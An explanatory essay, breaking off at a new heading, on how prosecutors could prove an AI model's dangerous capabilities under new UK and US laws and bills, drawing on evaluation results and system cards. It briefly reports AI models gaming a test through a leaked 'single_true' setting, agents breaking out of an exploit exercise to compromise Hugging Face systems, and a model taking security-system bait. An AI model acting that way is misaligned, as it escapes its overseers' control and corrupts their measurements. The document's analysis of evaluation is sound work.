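# Proving in a criminal trial that an AI model has dangerous capabilities

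## What would a prosecutor have to prove if "unsafe" meant what a model can do?

Criminal law mostly punishes people for harm they caused, attempted or helped others cause. It also punishes making or keeping certain dangerous things, such as an unregistered machine gun, even if nobody is harmed. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have begun to write offences of this kind for artificial intelligence. Some are worded so that a company or a person would be guilty because of what an AI model can do, even if no one had ever used the model to do it.

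The obvious evidence for such a charge is a capability assessment, a set of tests meant to show what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping a novice with laboratory work. AI companies and government institutes already run these tests, mostly to decide whether a model is fit for release and what precautions it needs. A criminal trial would set a higher standard, because a jury would have to be sure of the results. No one is known to have been tried in the United States or in England and Wales for an AI model's capability alone, so although the rules about proof are old and settled, courts would have to apply them to a model by analogy.

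### Capability, safeguards and tendency

Most of the bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Each is a very large mathematical function that a company fits to enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, and that then answers what a user types. With a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in many steps, it can also write and run programs and complete long tasks. Developers do not program a model's abilities line by line, so they find out what it can do largely by trying it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, points out that some abilities surprise the people who built the model. The model may also give different answers to the same input.

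A model's ability to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network is a capability. The company may have trained the model to refuse such requests, filtered its answers, or limited access to vetted customers. These safeguards stop users from reaching the capability but don't remove it. Whether the model would break into a network without being asked, for example as a shortcut in another task, is a question of its tendencies, and a weak model may misbehave far more often than a very capable one.

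A Californian case, which Just Security recounts for other reasons, illustrates the difference between capability, safeguards and tendency. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two Presa Canarios, a large and powerful breed, and the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs' strength was a capability. A muzzle, which neighbours and professionals had urged Knoller to use, would have been a safeguard. About thirty earlier incidents, in which the dogs had bitten, lunged or got out of control, showed a tendency. The prosecutors could put all of this before the jury, along with a death, whereas a charge based on capability alone would have left them with only the dogs' size as evidence.

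A law that bans "a system" able to do something dangerous leaves open whether a court should judge the model with or without its filters. A developer on trial would argue that the system is the product customers used, with its filters running, and that this product cannot do what the charge alleges. The prosecutor would reply that filters block access to the model's capabilities without removing them. If the charge is developing or possessing the model rather than selling it, the prosecutor probably has the stronger argument, because a company's own staff can often use the model before the filters are added.

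A test produces a score, such as the share of hacking exercises the model completed, but a court would want a capability finding. This is a conclusion someone draws from such scores, for example that the model meets a stated danger threshold. It depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, and partly on judgement.

### Elements, burdens and two hurdles

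Lawyers call each fact that the prosecution must prove for a conviction an element of the offence. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof of every element beyond reasonable doubt, and English law has had much the same rule since *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). The defendant can generally stay silent. If the prosecution proves four elements overwhelmingly but leaves a reasonable doubt about the fifth, the jury should acquit.

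The elements of a crime generally include a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Just Security explains that most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly. The defendant must have been aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, but need not have known the law. For a capability offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the model could do the forbidden thing and that the defendants knew this or were at least reckless about it.

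The closest American precedent is *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a semi-automatic rifle that someone had fitted with parts from a military one. When government agents tested it, it fired more than one shot at a single pull of the trigger, which made it a machine gun in law. Staples testified that it had never done so when he fired it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he knew of the feature that made his rifle a machine gun in law. A capability assessment of an AI model is like the agents' test, which showed what the rifle could do but was not evidence that Staples knew about it.

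A legislature can create a strict liability offence, for which the prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew of or intended the prohibited fact. Strict liability is common in minor regulatory offences. But American and English courts both presume against it when a statute doesn't specify a mental state, and in *Staples* the court treated the long possible sentence as a reason to require knowledge. A judge would probably reason the same way about an AI offence with a maximum of many years in prison.

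To support a conviction, evidence must be both admissible and sufficient. Evidence is admissible if the judge lets the jury hear it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, and since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable. Evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could convict on everything admitted, taken together. If no reasonable jury could, the judge must acquit; judges in England and Wales have a similar power once the prosecution has finished calling its evidence. So if the charge alleged that a model outdid humans in most domains, a judge might admit a careful test of its hacking skill and still acquit, because hacking is only one domain.

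The wording of an offence matters because it determines what evidence the prosecutor needs. Legislative texts so far have described the link between a model and a danger in quite different ways.

### "Made or adapted for use"

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is already on the statute book, though it concerns a narrow danger. It makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The section did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent, and the official text still labelled it "prospective" in July 2026, so a prosecutor would have to check that ministers had since brought it into force.

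For a charge of possession the prosecution would need to prove these facts:

- There was a "thing", which the Act extends to programs, electronic information and services.
- Somebody had made or adapted it for use in creating indecent or prohibited images of children, or in making their creation easier.
- The defendant had it.

Nothing in that list is quite a capability. English law has used almost the same phrase for weapons since the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which covers articles "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person". Courts treat a flick knife as made for that purpose, but not an ordinary kitchen knife, although either can kill. For a kitchen knife, the prosecution must prove that the person carrying it meant to use it to injure someone. If judges apply this reasoning to image generators, and the similar wording is a reason to, they would treat a general-purpose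 image model like a kitchen knife. A tester who got it to produce an illegal image would have shown that it can do so, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the defendant meant to use it for that.

A prosecutor would prove the charge with evidence of how the model was made and distributed. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who take off-the-shelf models, train them further on large quantities of abuse imagery or on the likeness of one child, and sell the result. It also mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A prosecutor with the training images, the file names, the sales listing and the messages to buyers would have little need for a capability assessment. An assessment would still help if the defendant claimed that the file was something harmless. But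 section 72 does not expressly require a generator to work well, so a poor score would not obviously be a defence.

The factsheet also says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section contains no exemption in those words. Any protection for developers comes from the phrase "made or adapted for use", because a court would apply the section's wording rather than the factsheet's. Borderline cases are the likely difficulty, such as a developer who adapts a model for lawful pornography and trains it on material that nobody has checked. On the weapons analogy, this is not adapting the model for the forbidden use, but the point is arguable.

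Parliament eased the prosecutor's task of proving the accused's state of mind. Someone who possessed, supplied or offered a generator has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was, but they must prove this. English courts normally take such a provision to require proof on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, though they sometimes require the accused only to raise the issue, to protect the presumption of innocence. The defence does not cover someone who makes or adapts a generator, perhaps because the drafters thought such a person could hardly fail to know what it was for.

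Possession offences of this kind make testing difficult, because testers would have to possess the forbidden thing to examine it. The Act protects anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings. It also protects the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom in their own work. A company that wants to know before release whether its model could produce such images does not fit easily into any of these categories. According to the factsheet, another part of the Act, the Technology Testing Defence, lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing what the models can do.

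### "Capable of"

The American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems based on their capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, proposes a ban on any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level cognition or better across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The bill would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

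Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the bill itself on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Compared with the earlier wording, the bill drops "match", keeps only "beat", and replaces "a broad range" with "most", which are large changes for a prosecutor.

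To prove a charge under the "most domains" wording, the prosecutor would need a list of domains, an argument that the list is complete enough for "most" to mean anything, and a test in each domain. Every test would need a human score to compare with the model's, and somebody would have to choose the humans. A model may beat the average adult at nearly every written examination and lose to specialists in half of them. If the statute does not fix the comparison, the defence will propose the specialists. Proof would still be possible, because a model far enough ahead would beat any panel the defence could name. But if the model's results were close to the threshold, the argument would be about the definition as much as the model, and a jury that cannot tell which domains count towards "most" could easily find reasonable doubt.

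If the words "can easily be modified to exhibit" apply, the case would cover both the model as it stood and versions that somebody might have made by changing it. How much effort the testers themselves put in would also become an issue.

It is harder still to prove a breach of the ban on systems able to disempower humanity, because nobody can test for that ability directly. Assessors could measure parts of it, such as breaking into computers inside a sealed network, persuading volunteers, and working for days without supervision. An expert would then have to tell the jury that these abilities together would be enough to disempower humanity. That also depends on things outside the model, such as how well governments and companies would defend themselves. It is difficult to see how an honest expert could establish this beyond reasonable doubt.

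The British bill has the same difficulty. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition, which covers systems that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of a capability to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the relevant human authorities in the exercise of their functions. The bill would create new offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. A prosecutor would have to prove that a system could defeat the authorities, that it could cause serious damage, and that the damage would result from that capability. "Can cause" is easier to prove than "would cause", but proving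 each of these facts would still require predicting how a conflict between the system and the state would go.

The more practical part of the American bill is its list of warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes the introduced text, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deployment within a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the characteristics include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

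Testers can assess what a model can do. They can measure uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, by giving two groups of people the same task and only one group the model. Showing that a model can deceive a human being is close to trivial, and perhaps too easy, because a system that can play a bluffing game would seem to qualify. On a literal reading, a prosecutor could quickly prove that characteristic against almost any developer, so a court might well look for a narrower meaning.

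The first characteristic on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the models of Anthropic, a leading AI company, have recently improved on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. The statute gives no number for "greatly", so the jury would have to decide whether a doubling qualifies. Reason notes that "greatly" does not modify "automate", and argues that the bill therefore outlaws the leading companies' present models. That conclusion may be too quick, because "automate the process" could mean the whole of AI research or any piece of it, and a defendant facing prison would normally get the benefit of a real ambiguity. Reason also relies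 on a press release in which the bill's sponsors wrote that today's models can automate research. That general description would not prove what a particular defendant's model can do, so the prosecution would still need evidence about that model.

The phrase "could lead to" is also unclear. If the six listed characteristics count automatically, the prosecutor only has to prove that the model has one of them. If the prosecutor must also prove that the characteristic could lead to superintelligence in this model, the trial would need an expert on the future of AI, and the defence would easily find another expert who disagrees.

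The bill's state-of-mind requirement is fairly favourable to the prosecution, since its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The prosecutor would have to show only that an executive saw a serious chance that the model had a forbidden trait and went ahead, not that the executive knew it did. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would also punish attempts. In ordinary criminal law an attempt requires a purpose and a substantial step towards it, so a company that openly set out to build superintelligence might be guilty of an attempt even if its model fell well short. The prosecution would then rely on the company's plans and public statements, and would need almost no evidence of the model's capabilities.

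Neither bill looks likely to become law soon. The American bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and it will lapse if it has not passed when the session ends in early January 2027. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that improves AI, and has said that it might attract Republicans. In a bill that narrow, the words about automating research would matter most. In Britain, private members' bills rarely pass, and the government told the news service MLex that Sobel's was not the "right approach", but did not rule out narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

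### "Produces" and "poses a risk of"

Other drafters have focused on what chatbots produce. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to add to the Crime and Policing Bill an offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. The law firm RPC describes the proposal in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For adult users, the offence would cover content that promotes terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it would also cover pornography, encouragement of suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and other material harmful to children. Companies would have to assess and address the risks before offering a chatbot to the British public, and offenders could go to prison for up to five years.

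The government opposed the amendment and preferred to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act 2023, which a regulator enforces. RPC's note of 11 June describes the amendment as still on its way to the Commons, but the note is out of date, because the government had published its factsheet on the finished Act a month earlier. It is therefore safer to read the amendment as an example of drafting than as law in force.

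A prosecutor could prove "produces" by showing the jury a transcript, if the court decided that a single instance was enough. By that standard, a chatbot that gave a tester one vile answer on the five-hundredth try would have produced the content, and practically every chatbot on the market would be at risk. Otherwise, the prosecutor would also need to show something about how often the chatbot produces such content. Where the content is harmful to children but otherwise lawful, the prosecutor would also have to prove the user's age. A tester who poses as a child can show how the chatbot responds to a supposed child, but that may or may not count as showing the content to a child.

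The American GUARD Act, as introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would make it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk of" soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A companion offence covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The penalty is a fine of up to $100,000 for each offence, with no prison term. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, an unnumbered draft from 2026, also includes a GUARD Act as its fifth title, with a section headed "Criminal prohibitions". Anyone relying on the wording would need to check which version had advanced, since a change from "poses a risk of" to "is designed to" would change what a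 prosecutor had to prove.

Any fluent language model can write a seductive message to a child, so a chatbot's risk depends on how readily it does so in the conversations children actually have with it, with all the released product's safeguards running. The prosecutor would therefore want tests of the product as sold and in realistic use, along with a rough estimate of how many minors use it. The defence would want the same tests, hoping they showed a low rate. The introduced text doesn't say how low the rate must be, and "a risk" might mean any risk at all. On that reading the offence would cover everyone, and the main dispute would be over what the defendant knew.

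The evidence a prosecutor needs depends on how the offence is worded. In a hypothetical test, testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests for a working computer virus. The version on sale to the public complies twice. With the safeguards switched off, the same model delivers a working virus 700 times. If the offence is having a model capable of writing viruses, the 700 successes are strong evidence, though the defence will say that nobody could buy that version. If the offence is supplying a chatbot that poses a risk of spreading viruses, the jury needs the rate of two in a thousand, along with an estimate of how often people ask for viruses and what they do with them. If the offence is supplying something made for writing viruses, the training records and advertisements would be much better evidence than either number.

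### Cases that courts and prosecutors have seen

Prosecutors have charged the makers and users of dangerous technology before, but the cases lawyers usually cite when discussing AI involved a victim or a crime. Just Security describes several. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, on the theory that executives knew of a flaw in the fuel tank and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. These cases are of some use on state of mind, because they show what it takes to persuade a jury that a company consciously ran a risk. They don't show how to prove a capability that has not yet hurt anyone. *Staples* and the weapons cases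 are closer to that problem, though a rifle is far simpler to test than a model.

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI belongs with the cases about harm. It concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors issued subpoenas to the company and, as RPC describes it, are asking whether it could be criminally liable for information the gunman obtained from ChatGPT while planning and carrying out the attack. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said that a person in the chatbot's position would face a charge as a principal to murder.

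*Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the investigation began in April 2026, though the article looks machine-written and deserves some caution. It lists a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and a proposal for new legislation on 8 September. Its chronology ends on 10 September and includes no criminal charge against the company.

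A prosecutor who did bring a charge would have to prove the killings, which nobody disputes, and that the chatbot's answers assisted them. The evidence would be one man's conversations with the chatbot, so what the model could have told another user or a tester would hardly matter. State of mind would be difficult to prove. Aiding a crime generally requires the purpose of helping it succeed, and Just Security illustrates this standard with two prosecutions. Officers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, could be convicted because the company had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. The case against FedEx for carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies collapsed four days into the trial. FedEx had served the pharmacies just as it served everybody else, and a general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

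Uthmeier's proposal seems meant to avoid this obstacle. When a model takes part in a crime, the proposal would apply to companies with practical control over the model's design, training, deployment or safety settings. According to Nair, it would also create criminal and civil liability for failing to fix known loopholes. To use the loophole provision, a prosecutor would have to prove that the safeguards had a weakness and that the company knew about it. Tests of the model could be evidence of the weakness, at least.

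## How do testers get from a score to a finding that a model is dangerous?

Suppose an expert tells a jury that a model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computer network. Nobody has tried this on a real hospital, so the expert has inferred it from test results. Testers begin with a harm they fear and choose a task to represent it. They record the model's score, compare it with a threshold, and conclude that somebody could do real damage with the model. Each step relies on an assumption that a defence lawyer can question.

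| Step | What the expert assumes | A question in cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: criminals shut down a hospital's network | Lack of skill is what stops most of them now | Don't criminals already do this without the model? |
| Task: break into a program in a sealed laboratory | The task is hard for the same reasons as a real attack | Was anybody defending the program? |
| Score: the model succeeds in 80 exercises out of 100 | The successes come from the skill in question | How do you know the model had not seen the answers? |
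| Threshold: 75 counts as dangerous | Danger begins at about that score | Who chose 75, and what is different at 74? |
| Finding: someone could do real damage with the model | That person can supply whatever else the attack needs | Who could do it with the model but not without it? |

A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. For example, a perfect score proves little about whether the model is dangerous if the task has little to do with real attacks. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an American judge may keep an expert's opinion from the jury if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

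Some charges would not require the prosecutor to prove every row of the table. If a law banned systems that can find and exploit software flaws, the task and the score might be enough, because the task would directly test the banned ability. But the prosecutor would have to prove every row if the law banned systems that "uplift" the design of weapons.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evidence to produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, includes several on laboratory biology. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by doing the work. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 80%, based on the answers experts most often gave. Astra scored 63%, but it refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score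 rose to 90%.

Those percentages imply 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is above the threshold but is useful to the jury only if the refused questions were no harder than the others. The same test has therefore produced three defensible scores, one of which is below the threshold and so helps the defendant.

For another set of questions, scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used and added realistic mistakes, and Astra had to explain why each experiment failed. OpenAI gave the same questions to 12 independent experts and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36%. Astra scored 48%. On a separate test of laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below an expert threshold of 54%. If a prosecutor showed the jury only the test on which Astra exceeded the threshold, the defence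 could respond with the other result.

Outside testers have found high scores too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release, and the model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. When researchers introduced that test in April 2025, virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged about 22%, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Going by those scores, a novice with a good model in 2025 could already get better advice than most experts could give.

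The novice might still be unable to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI companies, outlines a more direct test, an uplift trial in which novices carry out a simulation of a dangerous procedure. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together represented a virology procedure. Both groups could use the internet.

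About four of the novices with a model (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five of those without one (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the model made success less likely.

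Anthropic had found a much larger effect a few months earlier, which it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 63% to plans from people who had used the model without its safeguards, and 25% to plans from people who had only the internet.

Anthropic's graders marked documents, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A question set gives the model a complete description of a problem, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and carry out the advice. Failures also accumulate over a long procedure. Someone with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps will finish all five about 8% of the time. Because so few people in either group finished,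 the laboratory trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The most useful uplift trial for a prosecutor is the one that best matches the wording of the offence. The American superintelligence bill refers to uplift in the *design* of weapons, so a comparison of written plans is arguably more relevant to it than a comparison of laboratory results. The laboratory trial is much better evidence of whether a novice could actually make something, and its results for the models of mid-2025 mostly help the defence. Those results don't rule out uplift from a model released a year later, but a prosecutor who wanted to prove uplift from Astra would need a new trial with Astra. A higher score on a question set still wouldn't show whether novices could get results by following the model's advice.

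Biology is even harder to test at the top of OpenAI's scale, where the fear is that a model could help an expert create a new pathogen. Testers can't responsibly set that as a task, so OpenAI uses harmless substitutes, such as predicting how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on that task, below the threshold of 0.60, where a perfect score would be 1. OpenAI writes that setting the threshold was difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That is a reasonable way to decide when to add precautions, but in a trial, lawyers could call any of the 14 to testify about why the threshold was 0.60 rather than 0.50 or 0.70.

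### How OpenAI decided that Astra was "Critical"

Companies generally write their danger thresholds in advance. The thresholds describe capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, and determine which safeguards the companies need. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level, in either of two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Hardened systems are those with extra protection against attack. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

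On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and it immediately tightened its security. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is nearly the opposite of the criminal standard. A company may be sensible to act on a one-in-ten suspicion, because a false alarm delays it by only a few weeks, but a jury with no more than that suspicion must acquit.

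The September finding rests on much firmer evidence, most of it from agent tasks. In these, the model works for hours with tools instead of answering questions, running programs and trying again when something fails. Some tasks take place in a cyber range, a practice network built for attackers to break into. Others use real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that it directs. The specialists supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

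Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system, and within 12 hours it had used one to gain control that an ordinary user should not have.

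Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

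If "Critical" were an element of a crime, the defence would start by disputing the word "many" in its definition, since OpenAI's specialists tested a browser and an operating system. Irregular's successes add phones and cloud databases, but the defence would say that the systems Astra broke were not hardened enough. The prosecutor could answer that "hardened" does not mean "fully hardened", and that OpenAI's own targets were hardened. The defence could also dispute "without human intervention", because somebody told Astra that its first browser attack had worked against the wrong version. Most jurors would probably think this small intervention trivial, but the defence is entitled to ask what the model would have done if nobody had noticed the mistake.

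OpenAI's judgement looks right as a decision about safeguards, but it doesn't fully prove every part of OpenAI's own definition. Most of the gaps would disappear if the offence were narrower. If the charge were that Astra could find an unknown flaw in a major browser and use it to run commands on the computer, the specialists' test would be close to conclusive, because running the attack shows whether it works and the browser's makers can confirm that the flaw was new.

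### False positives

A model may score high for reasons other than the skill being tested. The most likely reason is that its training data included the answers, which AI researchers call contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models turn known flaws in V8 into working attacks. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the result. In one exercise, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program.

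OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Those two are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorized a published answer to them.

A model may also find a shortcut in the test itself. In one biology task, OpenAI gave models five designed proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI's staff found the problem by analysing transcripts of the models' work, and have since retired the test. Astra had scored zero on it anyway. A lawyer on either side should ask the testers how many transcripts they read, because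 OpenAI's staff could not have found the leak from the score alone.

The marking can also be wrong. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser software. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark's public marking program could not identify the faulty part of the code accurately enough, so it added another AI agent to check. This probably improved the results, but a jury would be relying on one model's assessment of another's work, so the prosecutor would be wise to have a person check many of the marks.

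In another test, on DNA design, a program scored each design by predicting how well it would work, and the predictions were not confirmed in a laboratory. A model could raise its score by learning the program's mistakes. OpenAI is retiring this test too, though Astra scored far below the threshold.

Disclosures like these would give the defence plenty to attack, but they also show the jury that the testers looked for errors and corrected them. If an assessment mentions no errors, it may be because nobody checked for them.

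### The Hugging Face incident

The fourth kind of evidence is a real event. In July 2026, AI agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on ExploitGym, a test of 869 exercises in attacking software. OpenAI, which was running the test, paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. OpenAI has said Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

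The agents' work would be worthless as a test result because they had gone outside the exercise, but it is better evidence of capability than a score. The systems were real, so no expert has to argue that the task resembles the harm, and the usual objection that laboratory targets are easier than real ones does not apply.

An incident has its own weaknesses, though. It happens once, against one target with whatever faults it has that day, and nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions. Success may depend as much on the victim's security as on the attacker's skill. The prosecutor would need complete logs to show that the agents did the work without a human's help, and would have to prove which model they were running. An incident involving one model is also weak evidence about another, so the Hugging Face logs would hardly help if the charge concerned Astra.

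A further test, which OpenAI based on the incident, shows how easily capability and tendency are confused. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, so a prosecutor who used these rates to measure hacking ability would rank the two models in the wrong order.

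### Perplexity as a yardstick

All these tests depend on someone's choice of tasks. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that avoids most of those choices.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. Testers average the loss over a large amount of text that was not in the model's training data. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

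Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of about 2. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

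The proposal is for an industry standard, not a criminal law. A law that banned models below a stated perplexity would appeal to prosecutors because it would need no list of domains, panel of human experts or decision about refusals. But the number doesn't identify a danger, and Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know what the abilities he expects in that range will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but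 scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov and his colleagues found a similar drift among models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. When they held perplexity constant, scores on the same kind of index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models. The index summarizes tests that people chose, so it doesn't settle what "capable" means, but the gap between 127 and 149 is too large to dismiss.

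Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them better at prediction. Measuring loss per character would correct for that, but not for differences in the text each company uses, so a court would need one neutral set of text that no defendant had trained on.

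Kaplan remarked that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." Prosecutors need a lower bound, because they have to prove that a model's capability reaches at least the level the law forbids. But loss gives a lower bound only on general ability. Patel (2026), summarising research with three colleagues, notes that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task, so a charge about viruses or hacking would still require tests in that area. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a general capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors in the companies to check the figures. This is more informative than perplexity, but it brings back most of the choices a defence lawyer would attack.

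### When experts disagree about an untested drug

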